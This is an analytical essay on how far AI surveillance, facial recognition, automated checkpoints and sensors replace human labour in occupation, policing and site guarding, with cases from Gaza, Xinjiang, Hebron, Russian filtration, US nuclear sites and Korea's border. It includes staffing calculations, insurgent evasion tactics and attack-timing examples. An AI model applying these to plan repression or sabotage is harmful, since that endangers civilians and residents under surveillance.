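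Israel's war in Gaza provides some evidence that checking becomes cursory when software supplies names faster than analysts can examine them. The army used a system called Habsora ("the Gospel") to propose buildings to bomb and another, Lavender, to rate individuals as suspected militants. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the general staff, said that the army had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that its new system produced 100 in a day. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing six intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that it belonged to a man.

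One person spending 20 seconds on each name could check all 37,000 in about five weeks, while spending a working day on each would take 164 people a year. So if the officers' account is accurate, much of the time saved came from hardly checking the names. The officers also said that a manual check of a sample had found about 10% of the names to be wrong, which would be some 3,700 people across the full list. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts had to examine each target independently.

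A vendor who advertises "90% accuracy" could mean either of two things. It could mean that nine out of ten people on the list are militants, as the 90% in that account does. It could also mean that the system catches nine out of ten insurgents, as it did in the imaginary city, where 92% of the people on the list were not insurgents.

### How a data platform made work for the police

Xinjiang's police used both software and people. In August 2016 Chen Quanguo, who had previously run Tibet, became the region's Communist Party secretary. According to Human Rights Watch's *China: Big Data Fuels Crackdown in Minority Region* (2018), police procurement notices from the same month confirmed that the region was setting up the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a system that receives data on individuals from many sources. Officers use its app to report whatever they find suspicious, according to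 Clarke, and the app prompts them to investigate people the system has flagged.

Human Rights Watch later reverse-engineered the app and explained the procedure in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). If a household uses far more electricity than usual, the platform alerts a local officer, who visits, asks why, enters the reason in the app and marks whether the police should look further. The officer's answers become part of the record. Using a phone registered to somebody else or leaving the home district without permission can also set off an alert. Supervisors can see who has finished their tasks, which gives officers a reason to do them but not necessarily to do them well.

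According to a police bulletin published in 2019 as part of the leaked China Cables, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to re-education camps and placed another 706 in criminal detention, so two-thirds of those flagged were detained. The rate was probably that high because police had defined suspicious behaviour so broadly that almost anyone fitted the definition, not because the system was very accurate at finding bombers. New Lines Institute mentions a list of 75 official signs of Islamic extremism. A government that counts prayer as a warning sign will record few false leads, but it still needs people to fetch and guard everyone it flags.

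All this took people. In Chen's first twelve months, Zenz counted adverts for 100,680 security jobs, thirteen times the yearly average for 2009 to 2015. About 86% were for assistant police, most of them attached to new "convenience police stations", which stood every 300 to 500 metres in the densest parts of cities such as Kashgar. The assistants' main duties were patrolling, often in 24-hour shifts, and staffing checkpoints. By March 2017 the region had built or renovated an estimated 7,300 of these stations, and the adverts allowed for 12 or 13 assistants in each.

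Zenz estimates that Xinjiang had about 113,000 police in 2017, or 478 per 100,000 people, against 212 nationally. That is more than five times the 21,480 he estimates for 2007. Xinjiang does not publish police numbers, so the estimate is based on job adverts and on assumptions, such as that the police filled three-quarters of the posts they advertised. The national rate is also uncertain, because Zenz's own total of 2.625 million police works out to about 190 per 100,000 people, which would widen the gap.

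Expressed as a force ratio, 478 per 100,000 is 4.8 per 1,000, a little less than India had in Punjab. But according to *Policing East Turkistan* (Carrdus, 2023), a guide from the Uyghur Human Rights Project, the figure excludes the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force whose troops also patrol on foot and run checkpoints. It also excludes the separate police and militia of the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state enterprise organised on paramilitary lines. Nobody outside the government knows how many troops the People's Armed Police had there. Zenz cites one report of 70,000 and anecdotal accounts of 200,000. Adding these estimates to the ordinary police gives a ratio of between 7.7 and 13 per 1,000.

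A region with some of the most intensive electronic surveillance in the world thus had about as many security personnel per head as a fair-sized counterinsurgency campaign, even though it faced scattered attacks and no guerrilla army. That count excludes volunteers and part-timers. Urumqi was divided into 6,281 small zones, or "grids", and an estimated 86,000 people helped watch them, including uniformed police and volunteers. That is about 21 per 1,000 residents in a city of roughly four million.

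Zenz concluded in 2018 that officials overstated what digital policing could do and that surveillance still depended on mass recruitment. The data platform made the extra officers more productive and gave them more work.

### Why the checkpoints came down

Much of the visible security in Xinjiang was gone by October 2021. *Terror & tourism*, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, described nearly all the razor wire gone from public buildings and armoured vehicles gone from the streets. The version in Taipei Times (2021) added that many checkpoints and police stations had disappeared, but Uyghurs still lived in "an invisible system that restricts their every move". A traveller interviewed in Global Voices' *How China is trying to turn Xinjiang from concentration camp into tourist paradise* (2024) saw checkpoints between cities and face scanners in markets in 2019, but none on returning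 in 2023. Police still registered the traveller at the railway station in the city of Yarkant.

The authorities went on buying surveillance technology. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the American research group C4ADS, found that police bureaus are the main buyers of surveillance equipment in Xinjiang and three other regions, and that they are acquiring AI-enabled biometric systems. The study used more than 300,000 procurement records, according to *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026). Such records are better evidence than a visitor's impressions because they show what the police ordered, but they do not show how many officers a system replaced.

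One reading of this history is that technology replaced people. Once the police have everyone's face, phone and relatives on file, a checkpoint's record of who passed adds little to what cameras and phone masts already record. At 12 assistants each, the 7,300 stations would have employed about 88,000 people, and closing even half would have released more than 40,000. On this reading, the police needed the 2017 recruits only while they built the database, and an occupier willing to recruit on that scale at first could later hold the same territory with far fewer people.

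Surveillance may instead have kept generating work, much of it out of visitors' sight. *Xinjiang's Repression of Uyghurs Has Evolved, Not Ended* (Zenz, Foreign Policy, 2026) draws on the account of Zhang Yabo, a former officer who served in southern Xinjiang until 2023. Zhang says that early that year, local officials received quotas for detaining residents for up to 15 days. To meet them, officials searched the past decade of people's lives for offences such as missing a flag-raising ceremony or owning dumbbells. They also repeatedly visited the homes of people who refused work assignments. The account rests heavily on one witness from one county, though Zenz collected reports of a similar wave of detentions in Urumqi. If it is typical, old records gave officials more reasons to detain people, and officers still had to make the arrests.

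Developments elsewhere in China also fit that reading. In 2020 the government formally listed "city management grid data worker" as a profession, according to *Weaving the Net*, a study of Shenzhen. These workers walk round their zone and type what they find into a mobile device. Carrdus cites a police ministry plan to put a station in every village or urban grid block nationwide by the end of 2025, so the ministry probably does not think cameras have made stations unnecessary.

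Fear may explain the thinner policing better than either. Between 2017 and 2021 Xinjiang's courts sentenced more than half a million people to prison, and the camps held perhaps a million or more. The China Project's *How China controls Xinjiang* suggests that the authorities scaled back the visible police because they thought they had achieved stability. The timing supports this, since the data platform was already running when police recruitment peaked in 2017, and the checkpoints came down only after the mass detentions. Many of the cameras were also gone by 2021, which is hard to explain if they had replaced the police.

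Software probably made it safer to withdraw officers from the street, since officials could quickly find anyone they wanted to detain again. But the withdrawal followed a detention campaign that needed an enormous number of staff, many of whom may have moved from checkpoints to prisons and village offices. Without later police figures, nobody outside the government can say whether the total number of staff fell.

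### Facial recognition, protest and police hiring

Better evidence on whether the technology saves police labour comes from the rest of China. For *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues collected 9,267 reports of protests, political demands and threats from 2014 to 2020. They also searched almost three million government contracts and found 28,023 that police and other security agencies had awarded to facial-recognition companies. They found that prefectures (the level of government below a province) with more unrest in one quarter bought more facial recognition in the next.

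The places with the most unrest also buy the most equipment, which makes it hard to tell whether the purchases worked. The researchers therefore used weather, because some kinds make unrest more likely and police purchases cannot change it. They predicted how much unrest each prefecture should have from local weather conditions and whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China on the same day. They then checked whether the weather had less effect on unrest where the police already owned more facial recognition.

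A one-standard-deviation increase in the stock of police AI cut the effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest by about a quarter. The basic estimate is significant only at the 10% level, but the evidence is stronger when the model allows for differences in population. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, had no comparable effect, so the result probably does not just reflect better-run local governments. High-resolution cameras without facial recognition did not reduce unrest. Where the police had bought both cameras and facial recognition, the effect of the weather fell by at least half.

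Beraja and colleagues also found that police forces hired significantly fewer people a year after buying facial recognition, and that desk jobs made up a larger share of the new posts. This is the most direct evidence so far that AI surveillance can substitute for patrol officers. However, the finding is about hiring, and the average prefecture hired only about 59 police a year, so a force could take many years to shrink this way. It is also limited evidence about Xinjiang, because the main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which make up almost 40% of Xinjiang's police AI contracts. In most of the prefectures it covers, people broadly accept the police, so a camera and a desk officer can do more there than they could among people who hide what they know.

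*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper presented in August 2026, tested the result with finer data. It used software to count cameras in 8.2 million street-view images and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cameras discouraged protests within about 200 metres, but some of those protests seem to have moved a few streets away, and camera density alone made no reliable difference to a city's total. Cities with facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense, probably because the technology lets police find organisers before a protest grows. Police then have to visit the organisers, so facial recognition may reduce the number of officers facing crowds but increase the number going to people's homes.

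Xu (2020) argues that digital surveillance lets governments spend less on keeping everybody content, because they can identify and repress the few people most likely to protest. Xu found that in Chinese counties that adopted it, spending on public services fell, while security spending and arrests of activists rose.

Surveillance can also get more work out of the officers a government already has. The sociologist Han Zhang studied 51,611 Chinese procurement contracts and found that cities had fewer protests after they began to monitor their own grid workers digitally. According to the Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026), these workers must carry phones that track them and upload live photographs to prove that they are on patrol. If a third of a force's reported patrols never took place, tracking could let it carry out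 the same number of actual patrols with a third fewer people. Such tracking needs little AI, and an occupier with lazy or reluctant local police might gain more from it than from installing more cameras.

### What an informant can find out

A camera can show that a man goes to a garage every night. An informant, such as his cousin, may know that the man is hiding from a creditor and that a neighbour with a clean record is the one storing explosives. The informant can also report a plan before anyone has bought or buried anything a sensor could detect. And because the plotters trust him, the police can send him back to find out more, such as who is paying for the explosives.

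Xinjiang's police kept using informants despite all their data. Turkistan Times' *Former Chinese Police Officer Exposes Endless Prison Cycle in East Turkestan* reports that Zhang Yabo told Deutsche Welle every village had several informants and that they were pillars of local police control. One was a car mechanic who had avoided prison by agreeing to inform. He had to report to the village police station every evening before eight, so an officer had to be there to receive him.

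Informants take up a lot of labour and are often wrong. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 staff and between 170,000 and 190,000 informants for a population of 16 million, or nearly six staff and about eleven informants per 1,000 inhabitants. The staff had to recruit the informants, meet them and write up the meetings. People also inform for money or to ruin a rival, so their reports can be false. In Northern Ireland, an official investigation into the British army's most famous agent inside the IRA, known as Stakeknife, concluded in 2024 that more lives were probably lost than saved through his work. Phone records are not biased by greed or rivalry, and they can show that an informant was nowhere near the meeting he describes.

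Language models can process speech, which makes up for part of what sensors lack. If each of a million residents talks on the phone for ten minutes a day, they produce about 167,000 hours of speech daily. Listening to all of it would take some 34,000 full-time staff, more than the entire force of 20,000 that a ratio of 20 per 1,000 residents would provide. Software can transcribe and translate the calls, and a model can then search them for a grievance or a plan, which no keyword list could do well. The Guardian and +972 reported in March 2025 that Israel's signals-intelligence unit was training such a model on intercepted Palestinian conversations. These tools could replace nearly all listeners and translators.

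AI that monitors communications does less for detectives. People in a hostile city also say "I'll kill him" about football referees, and a model that wrongly flags one resident in a hundred produces 10,000 false leads in a city of one million. Insurgents who know about the monitoring can use code words, such as "wedding" for a bomb, or leave their phones at home. Hamas surprised Israel on 7 October 2023 even though Israel had intercepted Gaza's communications for years.

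AI models might also gain suspects' trust, at least online. In 2025, 404 Media reported that American police forces were paying for AI-generated personas that chat with suspected traffickers and political activists. The reporters found no resulting arrests, but models have improved a great deal since, and one officer could supervise hundreds of such conversations. This could expose insurgents who recruit strangers online, but it would be much less useful against a small cell of relatives who meet at home. To learn what they are planning, the police would probably still need a family member or neighbour to talk.

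## Automating checkpoints and the control of movement

A man who stores explosives for insurgents has to get them across town before they can hurt anyone, and soldiers may be able to stop him on the way. Movement control means deciding who may pass, where and when. Permits limit who may travel, closed zones limit where, and curfews limit when. Soldiers enforce all three at checkpoints, which take a lot of labour because the crew has five jobs:

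- *Identifying* means establishing who someone is. Cameras and gates can do nearly all of this for people whose faces are already on file.
- *Deciding* means letting the person pass, turning them back or holding them. Software can apply fixed rules, such as refusing anyone without a permit, but someone has to deal with the exceptions.
- *Searching* means looking for weapons and explosives. A scanner can show a dense object behind a lorry's seats, but a person has to take the seats out.
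- *Detaining* means holding someone who wants to leave. A locked turnstile can hold a pedestrian for a few minutes, until people come to take him away.
- *Protecting the crew* means guarding it against attack. Walls, cameras and remotely operated guns can replace some lookouts, though the crew still needs help nearby.

### Passport gates at airports

Airports show how much machines can do when almost everyone cooperates. At a British passport gate, a traveller puts a passport on a reader and looks at a camera. The gate compares their face with the photo on the passport's chip, checks government watchlists, and either lets the traveller through or directs them to an officer. According to the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *An inspection of ePassport gates June 2020 to January 2021*, one officer watches up to ten gates on a screen. The limit was five until 2017, when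 Border Force set out to automate much of that officer's decision-making. The target is to send fewer than 8% of travellers to an officer. The government keeps the actual share secret and, in an answer carried by Parallel Parliament, declined to discuss how the gates perform.

Officers at automated passport gates do more than watch screens. Neal (2024), in *A re-inspection of ePassport gates*, describes Stansted airport in May 2023 with 30 gates open. Three officers watched the screens, six questioned travellers whom the gates had turned away, and one walked the queue looking for trafficked children and other people at risk. There were therefore ten officers, or one for every three gates, plus three airport employees who helped people use the gates.

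Many of those turned away were EU citizens whose old applications to stay in Britain were still on file, sometimes even though a later application had succeeded. At Luton, officers had to question each of them and often detained them briefly. Better face matching would not have helped, because the problem lay in the records. By 2021 the Home Office already expected its next algorithm to reject fewer than one in 1,000 rightful passport holders. An occupier would start with far worse records than Britain's, because it would be working from captured population registers and residents would have reasons to lie.

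The gates also rely on staff who do not work for Border Force. In 2020 Heathrow withdrew the staff who guided passengers to the gates, and people began taking babies through them. Border Force shut the gates in one terminal until the airport sent four or five employees back.

Home Office documents list better use of staff, rather than staff savings, among the benefits of the gates. In 2016 Border Force expected passenger numbers to grow by 5% a year and its workforce to shrink by 11% by 2020. If both forecasts had come true, each officer would have handled about 37% more passengers, a substantial gain. An occupier who wants a city's economy to function would also value shorter queues.

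Singapore is extending automated clearance to cars. From early 2027, people at its Tuas land checkpoint will clear immigration without getting out, and one officer will be able to oversee several lanes remotely through cameras and an intercom. The Immigration and Checkpoints Authority's *Advancing the Next Chapter of the New Clearance Concept (NCC)* (2026) says that officers freed from the counters will move to profiling, interviews and investigations, so the change reassigns staff rather than cutting them. Lorries will pass through an X-ray scanner while software matches their number plates to cargo permits, and officers will inspect only those with discrepancies. A driver refused at a checkpoint in a hostile city might accelerate at the barrier, whereas one refused by Singapore will normally turn round.

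### Face scans in Hebron

In the part of Hebron under direct Israeli military control, about 33,000 Palestinians live alongside some 850 Israeli settlers. Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023) describes three systems soldiers use there. Wolf Pack is a database that records West Bank Palestinians' photographs, relatives and permits, and whether Israel wants to arrest them. Blue Wolf is a phone app for photographing people and looking up their records. Red Wolf scans faces at checkpoint turnstiles and probably draws on the same data. Amnesty relied on residents and on soldiers' testimony collected by Breaking the Silence, an Israeli veterans' organisation. In The Times of Israel's *Israel increasingly using facial recognition to track Palestinians*, the army replied only that it carries out "necessary security and intelligence operations."

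When a Palestinian enters the turnstile, Red Wolf compares the person's face with its records and shows the soldier a colour. According to Jordan News, green means let the person go, yellow means stop them for questioning and red means arrest them. If the system does not recognise someone, the soldier can link the face to an identity card by hand, and the software learns to recognise that face. A commander said people who crossed regularly came up green before they had shown any papers. The system can also keep people from their homes. A resident called Eyad told Amnesty International that soldiers can refuse to let someone through because their name is not in the database.

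Soldiers did much of the work of building these databases. Commanders gave prizes to the units that photographed the most Palestinians, and the highest count appears to have been more than 1,000 a week.

The Blue Wolf app did remove one job, because soldiers who wanted to check someone no longer had to call a "war room" and have an operator search Wolf Pack. The person being checked had often waited a very long time for the answer. If soldiers made 500 such calls a day and each took an operator four minutes, the app would replace about seven full-time operators.

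It is less clear that checkpoint crews shrank. The army has not published staffing figures, but Amnesty reports that Hebron had 21 permanently staffed checkpoints in 2019, six of them with turnstiles and facial recognition. That year the army added both new screening systems and permanent staffing to Checkpoint 56, one of the busiest. Even with only three soldiers on duty at each checkpoint, working twelve-hour shifts, the 21 checkpoints would have needed 126 soldiers, or 3.8 for every 1,000 Palestinian residents, not counting patrols. Red Wolf came into use in 2022, so it may have reduced the crews since.

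Closing streets saves more labour than scanning faces. Palestinians are barred from part of Hebron's Shuhada Street, so a walk of 100 to 200 metres becomes a detour of about three kilometres. In early 2025 the UN's humanitarian office counted 849 obstacles to movement across the West Bank. Soldiers staffed 94 checkpoints around the clock and another 153 some of the time. The remaining 602 were gates, earth mounds, trenches and roadblocks, most of which need no staff on site. Most of the burden falls on residents, who travel further and lose trade.

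At the large crossings into Israel, facial recognition has mainly saved time for the people crossing. NPR found in 2019 that Palestinian workers at Qalandiya, between Ramallah and Jerusalem, scanned a card, looked at a camera and got through in about ten minutes, compared with an hour or more previously. These workers already had permits, so the army had vetted them before they reached the gate. Israel also employs private guards at many crossings, so a count of soldiers would miss some of the staff.

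The army has continued to collect photographs of faces. In November 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims* described a Guardian investigation which found that the army had uploaded the photographs early in the Gaza war to use Amazon's facial recognition. The army declined to comment on its contracts. That same month, Muaddi (2026), in *Five minutes from home, and an hour at a checkpoint*, described a family dinner disrupted by a "flying" checkpoint, a temporary one that soldiers had set up between two Palestinian towns. Such checkpoints also reduce the number of soldiers needed, since a single squad that keeps moving can make drivers on ten roads expect a search. With a phone app, the squad no longer needs a fixed post to check who people are.

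### Staffing a four-lane checkpoint

Suppose a checkpoint on the road into a hostile city has four lanes, with three people in each lane day and night. One checks papers, one searches vehicles and one stands guard with a rifle. Filling each post around the clock takes about five people, so the twelve posts take about 60. If software checks the papers, eight posts remain, which take about 40 people. Supervising the software adds another post, which takes five people if it covers only these four lanes. If each supervisor can watch ten lanes, as at a British airport, this checkpoint's share is two people. The checkpoint therefore needs 15 to 18 fewer people overall, a reduction of up to 30%.

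Software could also reduce the number of searches. If each lane handles 60 vehicles an hour and a search takes five minutes, one searcher per lane can check 12 vehicles an hour, or one in five. If the software selects only 8% for a search, searches across the four lanes take about 96 minutes of work an hour, which two people can handle. That eliminates two more seats, or ten people on the payroll.

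Insurgents can defeat facial recognition by choosing a driver with a clean record, such as a baker who takes the same road every morning. The system would identify the baker but would not detect a rifle under the flour sacks. The force therefore has to search some vehicles at random, which reduces the manpower saved. Scanners help more because they examine the load rather than the driver. But a lorry full of engine parts contains hundreds of dense metal objects, and when the scanner flags one, someone has to unload the lorry to reach it. Body searches add to the staffing because a force that does not want male soldiers handling women needs female searchers on every shift.

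Remote operation can make searches safer but not faster. A soldier behind a wall can watch a driver through a camera and tell him over a loudspeaker to get out, open the boot and lift his shirt, but someone still has to look under the seats.

Detaining a suspect takes at least two people, who must be nearby before anyone knows they will be needed. On most days they mostly wait, so sharing them between checkpoints could substantially reduce the number needed. Keeping two people on standby at each of ten checkpoints takes 20 seats, or about 100 people at five people per seat. If locked turnstiles and rising bollards could hold a suspect for ten minutes, three mobile teams of four might cover all ten checkpoints with 12 seats, or about 60 people. But an armed man who realises he is trapped could use those ten minutes to shoot at the crew or detonate a bomb. The force would have to either keep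 guards at the checkpoint or leave it unstaffed and trust the barriers to hold him.

### Russian filtration

Russia's "filtration" of Ukrainians is a far more thorough check, and in 2022 it relied mostly on people. After Russian forces attacked Mariupol, they and their local allies made people from the area go through filtration before they could leave or travel between towns. Human Rights Watch reported that year that officials photographed and fingerprinted people, searched their phones and questioned them about their politics and any links to the Ukrainian army. They made some men undress to check for tattoos and for bruises from firing a rifle. People who passed received a slip of paper to show at checkpoints, and some who failed went to prison. Researchers at Yale University identified 21 filtration sites in and around the Donetsk region.

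Some people waited hours for their turn and others almost a month, which suggests there were too few examiners. If a town has 100,000 adults and each interview takes one official half an hour, interviewing everyone takes 50,000 hours. That is a year's work for 28 officials, or a month's work for about 330.

AI could speed this up considerably. A soldier scrolling through a phone may miss a message from two years ago. Software can copy the phone's contents, and a language model can search them for army contacts or patriotic jokes. If that cut the average interview to ten minutes, about 110 officials could process the town in a month. But Ukrainians learned to delete messages or carry a spare phone, and officials grew suspicious of empty phones and asked more questions. Faster phone searches also would not reduce the work of the officials who undressed men to look for bruises.

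Russia now has to do these checks in fewer places. Since October 2023 it has made most Ukrainians arriving from third countries, including people returning to homes in occupied areas, enter through Moscow's Sheremetyevo airport. The head of Russia's border service said in May 2024 that about 107,000 had arrived there and that officials had refused entry to 24,000, or 22%. That is nearly three times the share of travellers that Britain aims to send to an officer, and British officers let through most of the people they question. In March 2025 President Putin ordered Ukrainians living in Russia without legal status to obtain it or leave by 10 September. Russia treats the occupied regions as its own territory, so residents there who had refused Russian passports also risked expulsion, and officials could pressure them without meeting them at a checkpoint.

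### Control through phones, vehicles and payments

Officials in an office can restrict people's movement if travel requires the government's permission. Officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou did this in June 2022, when customers of several rural banks planned to protest over frozen deposits. At the time, China required people to show a green health code on their phones to use public transport and enter most buildings. A handful of officials turned the codes of 1,317 depositors red, which stopped many of them from travelling or left them in quarantine. The authorities later punished five officials for it.

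That number leaves out the guards and shop assistants who enforced the codes by checking phones at station entrances and shop doors across the country. No police force had to pay them, and they cooperated because they feared the virus or the penalties. An occupier could order hostile shopkeepers to do the same, but it would then need inspectors to find those who let their neighbours through unchecked.

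Blocking ticket purchases takes fewer people because the ticket system can refuse the sale. In 2018 China stopped people on official blacklists from buying plane tickets 17.5 million times. Number-plate readers can monitor every road out of a city, so police need to send a car only when a listed vehicle passes. A driver can avoid detection by using a relative's car or copying the plates of a similar one, but this takes effort and adds to the risk of getting caught.

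Canada's experience suggests that financial pressure can shrink a blockade but may not end it. When protesters blocked central Ottawa with lorries in February 2022, the government let banks freeze accounts without a court order, and they froze more than 200. Officials said this persuaded some protesters to leave. Clearing the rest still took hundreds of police officers and a whole weekend. Freezing accounts would achieve less where people are paid in cash or can borrow from relatives.

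Curfews are easier to monitor than daytime traffic because everybody outdoors is breaking the rule. A drone with a thermal camera can find them without identifying them, though soldiers still have to detain them.

Phones allow the closest tracking, as long as people carry them. In September 2025 Russia began requiring many foreign workers in Moscow and the surrounding region to install an app that reports their location. If the app sends nothing for three working days, the authorities can remove the worker from the migration register, which makes it illegal to stay. This gives workers who could lose a job and a home good reason to keep reporting their location, but it gives no such reason to people already in hiding.

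An occupier could treat a silent phone as an alarm, but phones also run out of battery and break. In a town of 100,000 people, if 5% of phones went silent on an average day and each case took ten minutes to check, the force would need about 170 full-time staff. If the force waited longer before reacting and only 0.5% of phones set off an alarm each day, it would need only 17, but anyone who left their phone at home could move around unseen for longer.

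People can also avoid checkpoints by crossing elsewhere on foot. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, Israel suspended the permits of well over 100,000 West Bank Palestinians who worked in Israel or its settlements. Suspending the permits took little labour, and most of the workers stopped going. By Israeli estimates, tens of thousands have since crossed without permits, some by climbing the separation wall with ladders and ropes. Israel has had to send police and soldiers to catch them, and some of those crossing have died from falls or gunfire.

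## Automating the guarding of sites and borders

Guarding looks like the easiest of the five functions to automate, because most guarded sites have areas where nobody should be. A machine can pick out a man on a ladder at a separation wall much more easily than a baker with a rifle hidden under his flour sacks. A power station has a fixed, known perimeter, and its few legitimate visitors come through a gate. If a camera detects a person between two fences at night, the software does not have to work out who he is or what he believes.

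Guarding sites also takes many people, because guards have to be at their posts whether or not anyone attacks. Idaho National Laboratory's *Physical Security*, a list of American research reports, includes a finding that security forces make up nearly 20% of the workforce at several nuclear plants. Protecting the plants accounts for about 7% of the cost of generating their power, and half of that is labour. Those plants are in a country at peace, whereas an occupier would also have to guard bridges, substations and fuel depots without knowing which one saboteurs will choose.

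### Detecting, delaying and responding

Guarding a site involves detecting intruders, delaying them and responding. Detecting includes checking whether an alarm is real. Fences, locked doors and gunfire delay intruders. Responding means getting enough people to the intruders to stop them, and usually to arrest them.

The guards have to arrive before the intruders finish. Suppose saboteurs need one minute to cut a power station's fence, three to cross the yard and force a door, and two to wreck the controls. A fence sensor that detects the first cut gives six minutes' warning. If an operator takes one minute to check the camera and the guards then take four to arrive, they get there with a minute to spare. If the only sensor is on the door and the alarm sounds as the door gives way, two minutes remain and the guards arrive three minutes too late.

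One of the Idaho reports proposes measuring a site's security as the probability that its defences detect, delay and neutralise attackers before they achieve their objectives. In a simplified version, suppose a site detects 95% of attacks, its barriers hold long enough in 90% of those, and its guards win 80% of the fights that follow. It then stops 68% of attacks. Because detection is already good, perfect sensors would raise this only to 72%, while guards who won 95% of their fights would raise it to 81%.

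Sensors can greatly reduce the number of guards a site needs, because much of the labour goes into watching. Consider a site with eight watch posts and a response team of six, all staffed around the clock. Filling these 14 positions takes about 68 people. If cameras and fence sensors let two people in a control room replace the eight watchers, the remaining eight positions take about 39 people, a cut of more than 40%. To reduce the number of responders as well, the force would have to share the response team between sites. The team would then have further to travel, so each site would need stronger barriers.

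### Remote guns and robots at American nuclear sites

In 2005 the US government announced remotely operated guns for Y-12, a complex in Tennessee that stores highly enriched uranium for nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Remotely controlled guns guarding Y-12 high-security sites* describes how an officer in a control room finds a target through cameras and scopes, aims a rifle with electric actuators, and fires. Fatigue and flinching do not affect the gun's aim, and its accuracy sometimes exceeds that of the best human snipers. The officer is out of danger and can decide more calmly whether to shoot. For safety, each system needs two operators, but one control room can respond to threats in several places.

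Sandia tested the guns against mock attackers and in computer simulations. In many of the simulations, the guns delayed attackers longer, giving human responders a better chance of stopping them. Neither test measured staff savings, and the government did not promise any. A senior official at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the American weapons complex, called the guns "a force multiplier" and not a replacement for guards, according to American City & County's *Remote Weapons System Deployed At Oak Ridge Nuclear Plant*.

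In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through several fences at Y-12 before dawn and reached the building that holds the uranium. They had time to spray paint and splash human blood before guards detained them. According to the opening statement at a U.S. House hearing, the first guard on the scene reportedly did not respond with appropriate urgency. The Energy Department's inspector general found that a camera that could have shown the break-in had been broken for months. Working equipment would have helped the guards, but even the most accurate gun was of no use because the activists were unarmed and someone had to arrest them in person.

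The claimed savings are clearer for patrol robots. In October 2010 the NNSA put the first of three to work at the Nevada National Security Site, a former nuclear testing ground larger than Rhode Island. Security Magazine's *Move Over R2D2* (2010) reports that they drive random rounds for more than 12 hours without refuelling and check locks by radio tag. An operator steps in only when a robot finds something that needs a closer look. The NNSA expected the robots to save $6 million on cameras, lights and other equipment, and another $1 million a year on guards and upkeep. If a guard costs $100,000 a year and the whole annual saving came from wages, the robots would replace ten guards, or two posts staffed around the clock. These were launch forecasts, and no measured result appears to be public.

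In *The West End Protected Area Reduction Project is Complete*, the NNSA projects a much larger saving at Y-12, of $300 million to $500 million, from shrinking the high-security area by about 70 acres. Much of this comes from cheaper demolition and clean-up, since workers on the land outside the new boundary no longer need special clearances, so the figure is weak evidence of a saving in guards.

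Operators of commercial reactors have been slower to adopt remote guns. Idaho National Laboratory's *Advanced Security Technologies* describes a government research programme that supports them, whose planned accomplishments include deployment at one or more sites. *LWRS Physical Security Pathway* (McCrory 2020) says the programme's near-term goal is to let plants operate closer to the staffing that regulations require. The regulations require at least ten armed responders on site at all times, and filling those posts around the clock takes about 49 people. Unless the rules change, remote guns can replace only the guards a plant employs above that number.

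McCrory also presents a simulation in which attackers sabotage the power supply and pumps of a hypothetical reactor while its staff try to connect portable backup equipment in time. About half of 10,000 runs ended with damage to the plant, but only eight did when a barrier such as smoke or sticky foam slowed the attackers. Machines can also fill gaps left by human guards. In another simulation, guards took toilet breaks without a replacement and were not ready in 39 of 560 attacks, or 7%.

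But barriers can cost as much as the guards they replace. Designers of small reactors have considered keeping responders off site, where several plants might share them. Sandia National Laboratories' *Security by Design Light Water Small Modular Reactor* (2026) cites an earlier finding that this could provide the required security but would not save money, because the plant needed expensive barriers to delay attackers until the responders assembled. An army short of soldiers rather than money might still choose the barriers.

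### South Korea's border

South Korea plans to remove far more guards than any of these sites. Its soldiers watch the border with North Korea from general outposts, a line of guarded positions along a fence south of the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ). In April 2026 the defence minister said that an AI-based system would reduce the guards there from about 22,000 to about 6,000, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Only 1% of Needed GPUs Secured, No Place to Store Them*. Stars and Stripes (2026) gives 2040 as the target date. Along the 248-kilometre demarcation line, the number of guards per kilometre would fall from about 89 to about 24.

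South Korea has little choice but to automate, because its supply of young men is shrinking. Its armed forces fell from about 620,000 in 2017 to 450,000 in July 2025, according to 김 (2026), in *[K-국방 AX] MDL 남쪽 10m의 경고…줄어드는 병력, 다가온 위협*, a column by a defence researcher who served for 31 years. The number of 20-year-old men is likely to fall from about 230,000 in 2025 to 140,000 in 2040, while the border will stay the same length. Guard numbers would probably fall even if the machines worked badly, so a smaller force in 2040 will not by itself show that machines replaced guards.

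AI already does some of the surveillance along the DMZ, according to *South Korean Military-AI Integration* (Choi, 2026). In October 2026 South Korea's army told parliament that it would convert its troop-centred guarding of the border and coast into an AI-based system, according to *육군 'GOP 경비여단' 창설 추진...군단별 DMZ경계작전 일원화* (박, 2026). Front-line brigades now take turns at the fence. From October 2027 two divisions will have dedicated guard units instead, and brigades devoted to guarding will follow if the trial goes well, according to *Army plans new GOP security units as border surveillance shifts toward AI* (Hwang, 2026). The army says that this will let its combat units concentrate on training, so those units would be moved off guard duty rather than cut.

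The equipment has a poor record so far. Yang, in *Forward Area Modernization System Still Defective*, reports 2,749 malfunctions and errors in South Korea's border surveillance system in the five years to August 2020. In the first half of that year, an average company outpost had a false alarm every four and a half minutes, or 320 a day, because a landing bird or a strong wind could set off the sensors. If an operator took a minute to dismiss each one on a screen, the task would take over five hours a day. Sending two soldiers out for 20 minutes each time would take 213 hours of work a day, or 27 soldiers on eight-hour shifts. South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff collected the false-alarm figures to justify buying a replacement system, so they had an interest in finding faults.

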